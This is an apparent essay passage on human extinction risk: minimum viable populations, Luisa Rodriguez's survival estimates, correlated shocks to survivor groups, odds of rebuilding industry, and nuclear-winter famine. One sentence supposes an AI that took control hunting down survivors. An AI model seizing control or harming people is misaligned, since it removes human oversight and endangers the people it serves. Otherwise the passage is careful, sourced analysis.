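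Inbreeding works more slowly. Most people carry some harmful gene variants that have little effect unless a child inherits the same one from both parents. This happens more often when the parents are related, and in a small closed population everyone eventually is. Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014), in *Genetics in conservation management*, give the standard formula for the share of genetic variation that remains after *t* generations:

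(1 − 1/(2*N*))^*t*

The effective population size, *N*, is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variation as fast as the real one. If *N* is 50, the population loses 1 per cent of its variation each generation and about 5 per cent over five generations. Frankham and colleagues predict that the five-generation loss would reduce a wild population's average fitness, meaning its success in surviving and reproducing, by 26 per cent.

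Conservationists have long used a "50/500" rule, under which an effective population size of 50 prevents serious inbreeding in the short term and 500 preserves the ability to evolve indefinitely. Frankham and colleagues recommend doubling both numbers. The headcount must be larger than the effective size because some individuals have many offspring and others have none. A group of 10 men and 90 women has an effective size of 36, because ten men father all the children. In wildlife, the effective size averages about 10 to 20 per cent of the headcount. At that ratio, the doubled thresholds require 500 to 1,000 individuals for the short term and 5,000 to 10,000 for the long term. The ConservationBytes blog post *We're sorry, but 50/500 is still too few* (2014) gives headcounts of 250 to 500 and 2,500 to 5,000 for the old rule.

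The formula also shows that a small population loses much less genetic variation if it grows quickly. An effective population that stays at 50 for twenty generations loses 18 per cent of its variation, while one that starts at 50 and doubles every generation loses only about 2 per cent, however long it lasts, because nearly all of the loss happens in the first few generations. Doubling requires about four surviving children per couple, so survivors who could feed large families would face much less risk from inbreeding.

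A larger population gives less protection against droughts, epidemics and other disasters that strike everyone in one place at once. A thousand people who depend on the same harvest can all starve in the same year.

### Why estimates range from a hundred to many thousands

Brook, Traill and Bradshaw (2006), in *Minimum viable population sizes and global extinction risk are unrelated*, fitted five models to population records for 1,198 species, then simulated how many individuals each species needed for a 90 per cent chance of lasting 100 years. The median was 1,377 when they combined the models, but the results varied widely by model. The three models in which a population tends to recover after a fall, because fewer animals compete for food and space, gave medians between 335 and 391. The two models without this tendency gave medians of about 99,000 and 250,000.

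Human survivors would also have more land and supplies per person, which supports the lower figures. But very small groups might lose skills and cooperation as their numbers fell, and then be unable to recover. Knowing more about a species does little to settle the number. Brook and colleagues found that body size, breeding rate, range and human pressure together explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in their estimates. Variation in the local environment mattered more.

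Traill, Bradshaw and Brook (2007), in *Minimum viable population size*, converted published estimates for 212 species to a common standard, the population needed for a 99 per cent chance of lasting 40 generations, with inbreeding and occasional catastrophes included. For humans, 40 generations is about a thousand years. The median was 4,169 individuals across all species and 3,876 for mammals. Their conversion equation shows roughly how much each part of the standard affects the estimate.

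| Change in the standard | Required population multiplies by |
|---|---|
| A 99% chance of survival instead of 90% | 8.6 |
| 40 generations instead of 4 | 2.7 |
| Including inbreeding | 3.4 |
| Including catastrophes | 1.5 |
| All four changes | about 120 |

An estimate of 100 individuals under the loosest standard therefore becomes about 12,000 under the strictest, even when the assumptions about the animals are the same. The factors are only averages and explained about 6 per cent of the differences between published estimates. Traill and colleagues warn that there is no simple short-cut to the figure for a particular species.

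Some of the same researchers later argued in *Pragmatic population viability targets in a rapidly changing world* that populations need thousands of individuals, not hundreds, to have an acceptable chance of surviving such shocks. Other ecologists object to general rules like this. *Biological and Sociopolitical Sources of Uncertainty in Population Viability Analysis* recommends that planners use several measures of risk instead of one minimum, because small changes in a model's assumptions can change the minimum a lot.

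### What past bottlenecks show

A genetic bottleneck is a sharp fall in population that leaves its mark on the genes of later generations. In 2023, a team of geneticists claimed, based on the genomes of living people, that our ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals roughly 900,000 years ago and stayed near that number for more than 100,000 years. Critics replied that analyses of the same kind of data using other methods found no such crash, and that the team's statistical method may have produced it. If the claim is right, and if breeding individuals made up the same share of the population as they do in wildlife, perhaps 6,400 to 12,800 people sustained humanity for thousands of generations. Biologists usually ask for only 40 generations, but the claim is too disputed to rely on.

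Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher, describes a more recent case in a 2020 Effective Altruism Forum post on the risk of extinction after a collapse. She cites a genetic study that traces today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews to about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Their descendants have higher rates of several inherited diseases, including Tay-Sachs disease and cystic fibrosis, but their numbers still grew by an average of about 1.5 per cent a year. The 350 is probably an effective size, in which case the real community may have had a few thousand members. They could also trade with the much larger populations around them, which the last people on Earth could not do.

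A paper by the economist Robin Hanson cites estimates that groups of about seventy people colonised both Polynesia and the Americas. Hanson took 100 people living close together as the minimum for humanity to continue. A reader who quoted the paper in comments on the post thought even fewer might be enough, since a badly inbred group could still grow and natural selection would gradually remove the worst genes.

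All of this evidence comes from groups that survived. A group of seventy that died out left no descendants for geneticists to study, so the evidence shows that groups this small can survive, but not how often they do. The settlers also already knew how to fish, farm or hunt, skills that many survivors of a modern catastrophe would lack.

### Rodriguez's three cases

Rodriguez assumed a minimum viable population of 100 to 1,000 people and asked whether a collapse of civilisation would leave fewer survivors than that. She considered three catastrophes and estimated the chance that each would lead "fairly directly" to extinction, by which she meant within about a generation.

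| | 50% die | 90% die | 99.99% die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial survivors | 4 billion | 800 million | 800,000 |
| Other damage | None | Ruined infrastructure and severe cooling | Ruined infrastructure and temporary climate change |
| Example | A pandemic | A nuclear war | A war with nuclear and biological weapons |
| People left after the aftermath | 10 to 100 million, if civilisation collapses | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Probably tens of thousands |
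| Extinction | Exceedingly unlikely | Very unlikely | Fairly unlikely |

The verdicts come from her summary. Later in the post, she calls extinction "fairly likely" in the 99.99 per cent case, but a commenter pointed out that this contradicts the rest of her argument, and it appears to be a slip.

Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere if half of humanity died and nothing else was damaged. If it did collapse, she expects the survivors to live at first on what was left in shops, warehouses and grain stores. She calls this the grace period, following Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*. By her rough calculation, the supplies would last several billion people between a few months and a year, so most of them would starve or die in fights over food. The much smaller number left might have enough for a decade, and could use that time to learn to farm, fish and hunt.

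Between 1 and 2 billion people already live by subsistence farming, and Rodriguez thinks that even if half of them died, more than 50 million would still have the skills and means to keep farming. To assess how everyone else would fare, she considered explorers who starved in places where local people lived well, such as the Franklin expedition of more than 100 men in the Arctic. Those men lacked knowledge that the Inuit had built up over generations. But Rodriguez found almost all the facts that would have saved such explorers in a popular survival handbook. Survivors would also have knives, lighters, tarpaulins and plastic bottles.

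A commenter thought she was too pessimistic about this case, arguing that half as many people would need half as much food and that the survivors could keep the best half of the farmland, oil wells and power stations running. Another replied that in a pandemic this deadly, workers would probably stay at home and industry would stop anyway.

If a nuclear war killed 90 per cent of people, the survivors' main difficulty would be growing food in the cold. Rodriguez cites models in which temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but by only 5 to 10°C in the Southern. She expects farming to remain possible in parts of Australia and New Zealand, and perhaps in South America and central Africa, until the climate recovers within about ten years. Even assuming the war destroyed 55 per cent of stored supplies, she thinks the rest would last the survivors at least about a year. She thinks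 fallout would kill many more people but would not reach everyone. She named David Denkenberger, who directs an organisation that studies how to feed people after such disasters, among the experts who did not expect humanity to fall below the minimum. He replied that he still considered the chance of extinction "non-negligible".

### Could scattered survivors find each other?

If 800,000 people survived, even the scarcest food supplies could in theory last them 50 years, so spoilage would set the limit. The greater danger is that they might live in groups too small to last. If they lived in bands of ten, there would be 80,000 bands, each far below the minimum size needed.

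Spread evenly over the world's land, such bands would be about 40 kilometres apart. Groups of 100 would be about 140 kilometres apart, because each would have ten times as much land. Rodriguez thinks many groups would meet within a generation even without trying to communicate, since people would gather at rivers, roads and abandoned cities. Others could light fires on high ground or repair radios. She also assumes cars would work for some years, but a commenter noted that petrol goes bad after three to six months, not the five years she allowed.

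These distances don't account for oceans and mountains, or for fear of infection or attack, which might keep groups apart for years. Rodriguez doubts that thousands of groups would all avoid each other for a generation, because larger communities benefit from dividing up work, but she lists this as one of her main uncertainties.

Even if the catastrophe leaves the climate and infrastructure intact, her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, which is close to the 99.99 per cent case. Eight thousand people living together would be well above her minimum. If they were scattered around the world, only a few groups might be able to last, and a run of failed harvests or storms could destroy those.

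### What happens if groups fail independently?

Rodriguez supports her conclusions with a simple calculation. If survivors live in *n* separate groups, each group has a probability *w* of dying out, and the fate of one group does not affect the others, then the probability that they all die out is *w*ⁿ. If *w* is 0.99, the chance that all groups die out is 45 per cent for 80 groups, but only about 1 in 3,000 for 800 groups.

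Her 800,000 survivors would form 800 groups of 1,000 people or 80 groups of 10,000. She considers a 99 per cent chance of failure much too pessimistic for a group of 10,000 and would put this chance, *w*, at 90 per cent at most. At 90 per cent, the chance that all 80 groups fail is about 1 in 5,000. If people instead gathered in eight groups of 100,000, each with an 80 per cent chance of failing, the chance of extinction would be about 17 per cent.

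So it can be safer for survivors to spread out, even if smaller groups are more fragile. Eighty groups of 10,000 that each have a 90 per cent chance of failing face the same risk of extinction as 800 groups of 1,000 that each have a 98.95 per cent chance. The formula also reproduces her turning point if we assume groups of 1,000 and a pessimistic *w* of 0.99. The chance of extinction is then 45 per cent for 80,000 survivors and 92 per cent for 8,000, and it reaches 50 per cent at about 69,000. She did not derive her guess this way, but the match gives some idea of how badly each group would have to fare for her guess to be right.

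The weak point is independence. Let *c* be the probability of a shock that kills every group, wherever it is. The total probability of extinction becomes

*c* + (1 − *c*)*w*ⁿ.

The table shows the effect of a common shock with a probability of 5 per cent, again with *w* at 0.99.

| Number of groups | Chance that all die, if independent | With a 5% chance of a common shock |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92% | 93% |
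| 80 | 45% | 48% |
| 800 | 0.03% | 5.03% |
| 8,000 | Practically zero | 5.00% |

The common shock hardly matters with 80 groups but accounts for nearly all of the risk with 800, and adding thousands more groups cannot bring the total risk below 5 per cent. The reassuring results for large numbers of survivors therefore depend on *c* being very small, and the calculation doesn't show whether it is.

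Groups can also share a fate without a single event that kills them all. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that conditions after the catastrophe are tolerable and each group has an even chance of surviving, but a 10 per cent chance that they are so bad everywhere that each group has a 99.99 per cent chance of dying out. Each group's overall chance of dying out is then 55 per cent. If 800 groups failed independently at that rate, extinction would be practically impossible, but the true risk in this example is about 9 per cent because all the groups face the same conditions. Uncertainty about whether untrained people can learn to farm in a cold and ruined world has the same effect, since it applies to all the groups at once.

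Rodriguez acknowledges that correlation would make her figures too low. She notes that nuclear winter would affect every group, and that trauma might make people everywhere less able to cooperate. But she considers independence a "pretty robust assumption" in the 99.99 per cent case, since limited travel would isolate the groups and they would differ in climate, skills and luck. This is a good reason to expect that storms, local epidemics and feuds would not kill everyone, but it is less convincing for cold or a persistent pathogen, which could be part of the original catastrophe.

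Her overall estimate of the extinction risk is also higher than the group model's. She writes that the extra difficulties of the 99.99 per cent case raise her estimate by 10 to 20 per cent over the 90 per cent case. A commenter quotes her range for the 90 per cent case as 1 to 10 per cent. If she means percentage points, her estimate for the 99.99 per cent case is between 11 and 30 per cent, far above the 1 in 5,000 she calculates for 80 groups. Most of her doubt seems to concern things the calculation leaves out, or the possibility that survivors would gather in only a few places.

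### What does "directly" leave out?

Michael Aird, who had commented on a draft, found it unclear what "fairly directly" excluded. Rodriguez excluded a second catastrophe and centuries of stagnation ending in extinction, but discussed later wars and weapons of mass destruction. She thought people who could barely feed themselves would be unlikely to use such weapons successfully. Aird replied that groups might recover the ability to use them before anyone restored law, treaties or a balance of power, so the lack of working technology might protect humanity for only a few months, years or decades. He also suggested that a partial collapse could be more dangerous than a complete one, because some groups would keep their weapons. Rodriguez expected fighting to subside once there was enough food for everyone left. Aird thought leaders might still want power, and people who had lost almost everyone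 they knew might want revenge.

The length of the period matters even without another war. A population with a 99 per cent chance of surviving each generation has only a 67 per cent chance of surviving forty. Rodriguez's estimates cover about one generation, whereas Traill and colleagues used forty, so humanity could meet her standard for survival but not theirs. The risk would fall if the population grew, which depends partly on whether the survivors regained their technology.

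Another commenter objected that Rodriguez uses "minimum viable population" too narrowly. Her range of 100 to 1,000 people is based on having enough genetic diversity, while biologists normally also account for natural disasters and bad luck. She considers disasters separately, so the objection is partly about wording. But her narrower definition explains how her minimum can be a few hundred people when the median for mammals is nearly 4,000. A reader who took her figure as the number needed to survive everything would be far too confident.

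The same commenter noticed that her group calculations for the two milder cases start from 4 billion and 800 million people, although she expects many of them to die in the violence that follows. Starting from the 10 to 100 million survivors she expects in the 50 per cent case would give fewer or smaller groups. This probably does not change her conclusion much, because her calculation for only 800,000 people still gives a low risk under most of her assumptions.

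Rodriguez reported spending only 5 to 10 hours on whether people could live without modern food, water and power, and 2 or 3 hours on farming after a nuclear war. For the 99.99 per cent case, she spent about an hour on whether scattered groups would meet, less than an hour on supplies, and about an hour on natural disasters. Her most important estimates rest on about three hours of additional work, along with expert interviews and her research for the milder cases. She described the study as a first step.

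Nobody seems to have studied the question more systematically since. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, no university has a department for this subject, and Rodriguez may have spent more time on the question than anyone else. One project she proposed was to work out how much more frequent or severe natural shocks would have to be to threaten populations of different sizes. She thought this would take two to ten hours.

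## Would the survivors rebuild civilisation?

Even if humanity survives the first generation after a catastrophe, people could remain foragers or subsistence farmers for the rest of the species' existence. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) sorts survivable catastrophes by whether the survivors lose only industry or farming as well. In either case, the survivors might stay as they are, regain what they lost, or die out in a later disaster. If they regain industry, they will be in our current position, able to develop new technologies and settle space but also to cause another catastrophe.

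Recovery would require the population to regrow, people to farm, villages to become cities and states, and at least one society to industrialise. The researcher Florian Jehn uses similar stages in the post *How long until recovery after collapse?* and warns that any estimate of their length is very rough. The evidence is much better for some stages than for others.

### How fast would the population regrow?

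If a population grows at a steady rate *r* each year, the time it needs to reach 8 billion is

ln(8 billion / starting population) / ln(1 + *r*).

| Survivors | At 2.2% a year | At 1% a year | At 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 million | 110 years | 230 years | 2,300 years |
| 80 million | 210 years | 460 years | 4,600 years |
| 800,000 | 420 years | 930 years | 9,200 years |
| 10,000 | 620 years | 1,400 years | 13,600 years |

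The time the population takes to regrow depends more on its growth rate than on the number of survivors. Regrowth takes about six times as long with 10,000 survivors as with 800 million, but ten times as long if growth falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

The world's population has never grown faster than 2.2 per cent a year, a rate it reached in the 1960s. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rodriguez also estimated that a population growing as fast as early farmers did would recover from a 90 per cent loss in about 240 years, which implies growth of about 1 per cent a year. Past farming populations usually grew far more slowly than that. A Happier World, a video series that summarises the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), puts the world's population in 2500 BC at about 80 million. By the mid-eighteenth century it had grown tenfold, to about 800 million,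 an average of about 0.05 per cent a year over more than 4,000 years. At that rate, 10,000 people would need 27,000 years to become 8 billion.

Survivors would probably do better than this, at least at first. Disease and shortage of land held early farmers back, but survivors would have plenty of empty farmland. They might also remember that germs cause disease, and soap, latrines and clean water are simple to provide. A mixture of sugar, salt and clean water prevents many deaths from diarrhoea. A reader of Rodriguez's work worried, however, that birth rates, already too low in many countries to replace the population, might not rise. But modern contraceptives would soon run out. Survivors also wouldn't need to number 8 billion to industrialise, since Britain did so in a world with a tenth as many people.

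### Would farming return?

Many survivors would never stop farming, because over a billion people already live by subsistence agriculture. The harder case is one in which everyone left alive is a forager. In a rough draft on recovery written in 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez points out that people in several separate regions invented farming within about 5,000 years of each other, all after the last glacial period ended 11,700 years ago. The leading explanation is that farming needs a mild and stable climate, and that people take it up fairly soon once they have one.

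Survivors would also start with better crops than the first farmers had. Thousands of years of breeding have made even old varieties far more productive than wild plants. But some of the newest varieties yield little without modern chemicals, and any of them could die out if nobody planted them for long enough. The soil might also be worse, because industrial farming has left some land salty or short of topsoil.

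Crops need phosphorus, which farmers now get from mined rock. Baum and colleagues expect survivors to find the accessible deposits largely depleted, while Rodriguez thinks there is enough for several centuries of industrial farming. A small population could get enough phosphorus from crushed animal bones, so the disagreement matters more for feeding billions of people than for restarting agriculture.

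Climate is a more serious obstacle. Over the past million years, warm periods have occurred roughly every 100,000 years and lasted about 15,000. People have had roughly modern minds for 250,000 to 300,000 years. That span includes three warm periods, but people took up farming only in the present one, which has been unusually stable. Baum and colleagues' starting guess is that one warm period in three is suitable for inventing agriculture, though they say the data are too sparse for a reliable conclusion. If survivors lost farming and did not reinvent it before the present warm period ended, they might wait hundreds of thousands of years for another chance.

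Greenhouse gases already in the air could extend the present warm period by 30,000 to 500,000 years, but they could also make the climate too hot or unstable for easy farming. Rodriguez gives the second possibility as the main reason she has become more pessimistic since writing her draft. MacAskill is less worried. He argues, in a passage quoted by Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), that rich countries could adapt to climate change, that farming would suffer less in temperate regions than in the tropics, and that frozen land further north would open up. But he was discussing whether warming could cause a collapse, and survivors of a collapse would lack a rich country's means of adapting. They could still move to temperate regions, so extreme warming seems more likely to slow the return of farming than to prevent it.

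Baum and colleagues drew their rough probabilities by hand to show that the estimates are tentative. They think there is a substantial chance that survivors never lose farming, and only a small chance that they lose it permanently.

### What do past collapses show?

Farming villages have often developed into cities and states. The earliest cities appeared 5,000 to 7,000 years ago, several thousand years after the first farms. Grain helped states form because it stores and travels well, which makes it easy to tax. But people may not welcome the change. The anthropologist James C. Scott argued that most people in early farming civilisations lived shorter and worse lives than foragers.

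States have also fallen many times, and others have usually replaced them. Between about 1200 and 1150 BC, Mycenaean Greece and the Hittite civilisation collapsed and Egypt and Assyria grew much weaker. The Western Roman Empire fell in the fifth century, and the city of Rome did not regain its peak population until the 1930s. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans in the fourteenth century, but Europe's population recovered within two hundred years and its technology kept advancing. A Happier World uses these cases to argue that civilisation is resilient.

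Past societal collapses are weak evidence about a global collapse. When historians say that a society collapsed, they usually mean that it became much less complex. *Theories and Models*, a chapter on societal collapse, lists the signs, including the loss of ruling elites, the rule of law, monumental building, long-distance trade and a single government over a large territory. A society can lose all of these while most of its people go on farming the same fields. Neighbouring societies also kept their writing, metalworking and seeds, and could trade with, teach or conquer the survivors. After a global collapse, there might be no such neighbours. Rodriguez observes that many individual societies never recovered, and that humanity's resilience came partly from having many different groups spread around the world.

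No collapse in history has killed more than 20 per cent of the world's population. The Black Death killed about a tenth. A few regions lost half their people, but we can still learn little from it about a 99 per cent loss.

The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed about 140,000 people and damaged or destroyed 90 per cent of the buildings, yet some trains were running within days and a bank reopened even though the blast had apparently killed all its staff. The city regained its former population within a decade. The recovery shows how quickly people can organise themselves after a disaster, but the survivors could draw on the rest of Japan, which still had a government, railways and trained workers.

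### Could industry begin a second time?

Industry began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, and it is unclear how much that depended on luck. Farming arose separately in regions that had little or no contact with each other, but by the eighteenth century ideas and goods travelled so widely that any successful industrial revolution would have spread before a second one could start. We would therefore expect a single case whether industry is easy or hard to develop.

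Some societies may have come close to industrialising before Britain did. Roman coal production, trade and demand for consumer goods all grew quickly around the first century BC. Under China's Northern Song dynasty (960 to 1127), people used blast furnaces, movable-type printing and water-powered textile machinery, and farm output grew even faster than the population. If bad luck stopped these societies, survivors of a catastrophe would have many chances to succeed, but if Britain had something rare that these societies lacked, survivors might lack it too.

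Economic historians disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution. Robert Allen emphasises that British labour was expensive while energy and capital were cheap, which gave people a reason to invent machines. Joel Mokyr emphasises the scientific revolution and institutions that rewarded entrepreneurs. Baum and colleagues note that if both sets of conditions mattered, along with many others, a survivor society is unlikely to have them all at once. But survivors would only need to copy the steam engine, and they would already know that it worked, so conditions that encourage invention should matter less the second time.

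Some survivors might not want to rebuild. If they blamed industry for the catastrophe, they might ban it. Rodriguez doubts that a ban would last, because every group would have to agree to it and keep it for thousands of years, while any group that broke it would gain an advantage. She notes that 26 countries have banned genetically modified crops, but finds it hard to think of a useful technology that every country has given up without having a substitute.

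### Would there be enough energy and metal?

Britain industrialised with coal that lay close to the surface, and miners have since removed most of the coal, oil and ore that was easiest to reach. Rodriguez still thinks enough is left for survivors to industrialise again. The North Antelope Rochelle mine in the United States, her example, produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain in 1850. It is a surface mine, so reaching the coal does not take advanced technology. John Halstead's *Should we buy coal mines?* gives the mine's output as 66 million tons a year, still more than Britain produced in 1850.

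These are rates of production, though, not measures of how much coal will be left. The faster people mine the surface deposits now, the less there will be after a collapse later this century. Location matters too, since a mine in Wyoming would be of little use to people in New Zealand, one of the places most likely to have survivors after a nuclear winter. Rodriguez thinks resources would allow humanity to recover once or even a few times, but is much less sure about many times. A Happier World is more pessimistic. It warns that 80 million survivors without accessible coal would find it extremely hard to industrialise, and gives this as an extra reason to close coal plants.

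Charcoal could replace some of the coal. It burns hotter, pollutes less and is renewable, and coal displaced it in Britain mainly because coal was easier to get than timber. Survivors could also use wind and water. Hydropower looks the most promising of these, because it returns a lot of energy for the effort of building it and many parts of the world have suitable rivers.

Generating some electricity would be fairly easy. During the Bosnian War, people made floating generators from car alternators and scrap. Generating industrial quantities would be harder. Researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year from it, little more than half of the 90,000 or so that the average American's way of life takes. Making steel, bricks and cement also takes enormous amounts of heat. These examples make a small electrified society without fossil fuels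 seem quite possible, but they don't show that a whole economy could industrialise that way.

Metal should be less of a problem. The richest ores are gone, but much of the metal is now in buildings, vehicles and landfills, often in a more useful form than ore. In the 1980s, a machinist built a metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. Salvaged tools could also save centuries of development. The first precise metal screws took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement, but a survivor who found one could use it to make more. Some scrap would be unusable at first, because even medieval European forges were not hot enough to melt iron.

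### How much knowledge would be lost?

The skills most useful to survivors are mostly common ones. Rodriguez told 80,000 Hours that a catastrophe might kill everyone who understood some obscure part of telecommunications, but it is hard to see how people would forget that germs cause disease. If 99 per cent of people died, there would still be many chemists with doctorates. She did not expect any essential job to lose all its workers unless 99.99 per cent of people died.

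A small group of survivors may struggle to pass on its skills. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich compares teaching to photocopying, because most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher. A large population can maintain or improve a skill because a few pupils surpass the teacher, but a small one may go several generations without such a pupil. Anthropologists call the resulting loss of skills the Tasmanian effect. One group of Tasmanians is said to have lost the ability to make fire, and people in the Torres Islands, in the Pacific, lost the ability to build seagoing canoes and were stranded.

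Survivors would have books, which the Torres Islanders did not. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 700,000 of them in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear-armed allies. About 80,000 are in countries that have very dry regions and are unlikely to be involved in a nuclear war. Books kept in dry conditions can last for centuries. Even one group that learned crop rotation or basic chemistry from books could teach it to others.

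Books help only people who can read them. If recovery takes a century or two, the original copies will still exist, but if it takes several thousand years, people will have to keep copying technical books they have no immediate use for. Surviving examples of a technology may not be enough to recover it, since Europeans lived among Roman concrete buildings for well over a thousand years without knowing how to make the material. Survivors who kept schools and some machinery running would therefore have a much better chance of rebuilding than foragers whose distant descendants had to learn from the ruins.

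### How likely is recovery?

Rodriguez has published the most detailed estimate. She starts with the roughly 10,000 years between the first farms and the first factories and treats this as the average time industry would take to appear if history ran again. In a pessimistic version, she assumes Britain was very lucky to industrialise when it did, and the average is 90,000 years. She then guesses how much faster or slower survivors would be.

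| What differs the second time | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but more leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Books and artefacts | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Inherited institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All of these multiplied together | 2.7 to 90 times |

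Dividing 10,000 years by these totals gives her best guess of 100 to 3,700 years, and dividing 90,000 years by them gives a pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000 years. The figure for institutions has by far the largest effect, and she calls it very speculative. Without it, her best guess would be about 1,100 to 18,000 years. It is also the figure least likely to hold after a long collapse, since people who had foraged for a thousand years might not have kept courts, property law or the scientific method.

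To get a probability, she asks whether industry would return before a natural disaster wiped humanity out. Her results match a simple formula. If *T* is the average time until industry returns and *E* is the average time until natural extinction, the chance that industry comes first is

*p* = *E* / (*E* + *T*).

She takes two values for *E* from research on how long humans have survived. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, so the natural risk of extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. The longer record of the whole genus *Homo* suggests it is below 1 in 870,000.

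| Time until industry returns | *p* if the yearly risk is 1 in 14,000 | *p* if the yearly risk is 1 in 870,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 years, as long as our species took | 4.5% | 74% |
| 10,000 years, with farming regained quickly | 58% | 99% |
| 1,000 to 33,000 years (pessimistic) | 32–93% | 97–99.9% |
| 100 to 3,700 years (best guess) | 81–99% | 99.6–99.99% |

Her headline range, 97 to 99.99 per cent, comes from the two lower cells of the last column. It leaves out two important ways recovery could fail. First, survivors might face greater dangers than their prehistoric ancestors, including leftover weapons, persistent pathogens or a damaged climate. If those raised the risk of extinction to 1 in 10,000 a year and recovery took 10,000 years, *p* would be only 50 per cent. Second, the formula assumes that industry will eventually return if people survive long enough. If there is a 30 per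 cent chance that depleted fuels or an unsuitable climate would permanently prevent this, *p* can't be higher than 70 per cent.

Baum and colleagues do allow for permanent failure, and their estimate of the chance of recovery is much lower. They think a society that has lost industry but has farming is about as likely as not to regain industry, because Britain's industrial revolution may have been a historical accident and each warm period between ice ages may leave only a few thousand years for another. They expect any recovery to come fairly soon, while survivors still have some of our knowledge and habits. They also expect successive civilisations to be smaller, mainly because fossil fuels will be depleted, though they have little confidence in this.

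Others have judged the chance of recovery without putting a number on it. A Happier World, following MacAskill, says humanity would probably recover from losing 99 per cent of its people, perhaps after centuries. Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on recovery for the 2023 collection *How Worlds Collapse*, considers unrecoverable collapse unlikely but says nobody can rule it out. The reader of Rodriguez's draft who worried about birth rates still expected survivors to reach twentieth-century technology within ten years in most scenarios. Rodriguez now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did when she wrote the draft, and warns that parts of the draft are probably substantially wrong.

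The moral conclusion depends on how likely survivors would be to rebuild. On the total view with a vast future, the last 1 per cent of deaths in Parfit's war are about 32 times as bad as the first 99 per cent if the chance of recovery is 97 per cent, but no worse if it is 50 per cent. Much of the disagreement about that chance is over how much the survivors would have lost. A figure well above one half seems reasonable for tens of millions of people with farms, libraries and scrap metal, but is much harder to defend for a few thousand foragers in a warmer world, whose descendants would have to reinvent most things.

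### Would a rebuilt civilisation be as good?

All these estimates concern technology, but Parfit's comparison depends on the value of the future that survivors would regain. In a comment on the A Happier World summary, Belfield wrote that the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world. He thinks they might be much worse for humanity's later progress than today's systems.

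Survivors who rebuilt an industrial civilisation might not abolish slavery again. According to MacAskill's *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future*, slavery is absent among the most egalitarian foragers but became widespread after people settled down to farm. In many agricultural societies, 10 to 20 per cent of people were enslaved, and in ancient Athens about a third were. At the end of the eighteenth century, well over three quarters of the world's people lived in some form of slavery or serfdom, and in the early nineteenth century less than 1 per cent lived in a democracy. Most people were therefore not free when industry began, and campaigners and governments abolished slavery over the next two centuries.

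Violence after the collapse could make rebuilding harder. The reader who expected such a fast recovery also worried that fierce competition would kill or push aside most of the people inclined to read books and rebuild, which could leave more aggressive groups in charge. Rodriguez expects more cooperation, because people who work together can grow more food and because research has found that looting is rare after hurricanes and tsunamis. But those disasters lasted days or weeks, and the victims could expect help from outside.

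Survivors might also keep our values or improve on them. Religious traditions and Roman political ideas have lasted for centuries, so the abolition of slavery might be remembered too. A society that knew how its predecessors had destroyed themselves might be more careful with dangerous weapons. Luke Kemp, in another chapter of *How Worlds Collapse*, argues that inequality and extractive hierarchy make societies fragile. If he is right, survivors might have a better chance of lasting than we do, provided they built more equal states instead of copying the old hierarchies.

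We can include these possibilities by treating *p* as the expected share of the future's value, as before. Suppose survivors have a 97 per cent chance of regaining industry, but their future would then be worth only half as much as ours. If we ignore any value in a failed recovery, *p* falls to 48.5 per cent, just below the level that Parfit's ranking requires. If the rebuilt world were worth 10 per cent more than ours, *p* would be about 107 per cent, and on the total view with a vast future, the war that killed 99 per cent of humanity would count as an improvement. Nobody has good evidence for either figure, and no civilisation in history has rebuilt itself without neighbours to learn from.

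## Which hazards could reach everyone?

If people survive in hundreds of separate groups, the main danger to the species is a single shock that kills every group. Most hazards that could kill billions of people would probably leave some groups alive.

### What would make a catastrophe unsurvivable?

People live in deserts, in the Arctic, on remote islands and at research stations in Antarctica. To kill everyone, a hazard has to reach all of them, either directly or by removing something they all need, such as enough sunlight to grow food. Unless it kills them at once, it also has to last longer than their stored food. It also has to be deadly despite any countermeasures they could take, such as closing borders, planting hardier crops or developing a vaccine.

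A hazard can be extreme in some of these ways and still leave survivors. If one killed 99.9 per cent of people, 8 million would remain. That is a hundred times the 80,000 below which Rodriguez suspects extinction becomes more likely than not. A disease that kills nearly everyone it infects may never reach an isolated island. A long run of failed harvests would kill more slowly but could starve the islanders too. An AI that took control could also search for survivors, unlike an asteroid or a virus.

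### How could a nuclear war cause famine in distant countries?

The explosions in a nuclear war would kill people mainly in the countries under attack. Fallout travels further, but the most radioactive particles come down within about a day, close to the explosions. The bombs that governments tested above ground in 1961 and 1962 had, in total, about half the power of today's active American arsenal. The tests did serious harm nearby, but worldwide exposure stayed far below natural background radiation. A war could produce considerably more fallout, though probably not enough to kill everyone.

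Cold and hunger would reach much further. If a city burns intensely enough, the fire can carry soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that washes most soot out of the lower atmosphere within weeks. Sunlight then warms the soot, which lifts it higher, and winds spread it around the world. It can stay up for years, blocking sunlight, cooling the ground and shortening the growing season. Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose this way, which supports the theory, but those fires put up at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, and the smallest war that researchers usually model produces 250 times as much.

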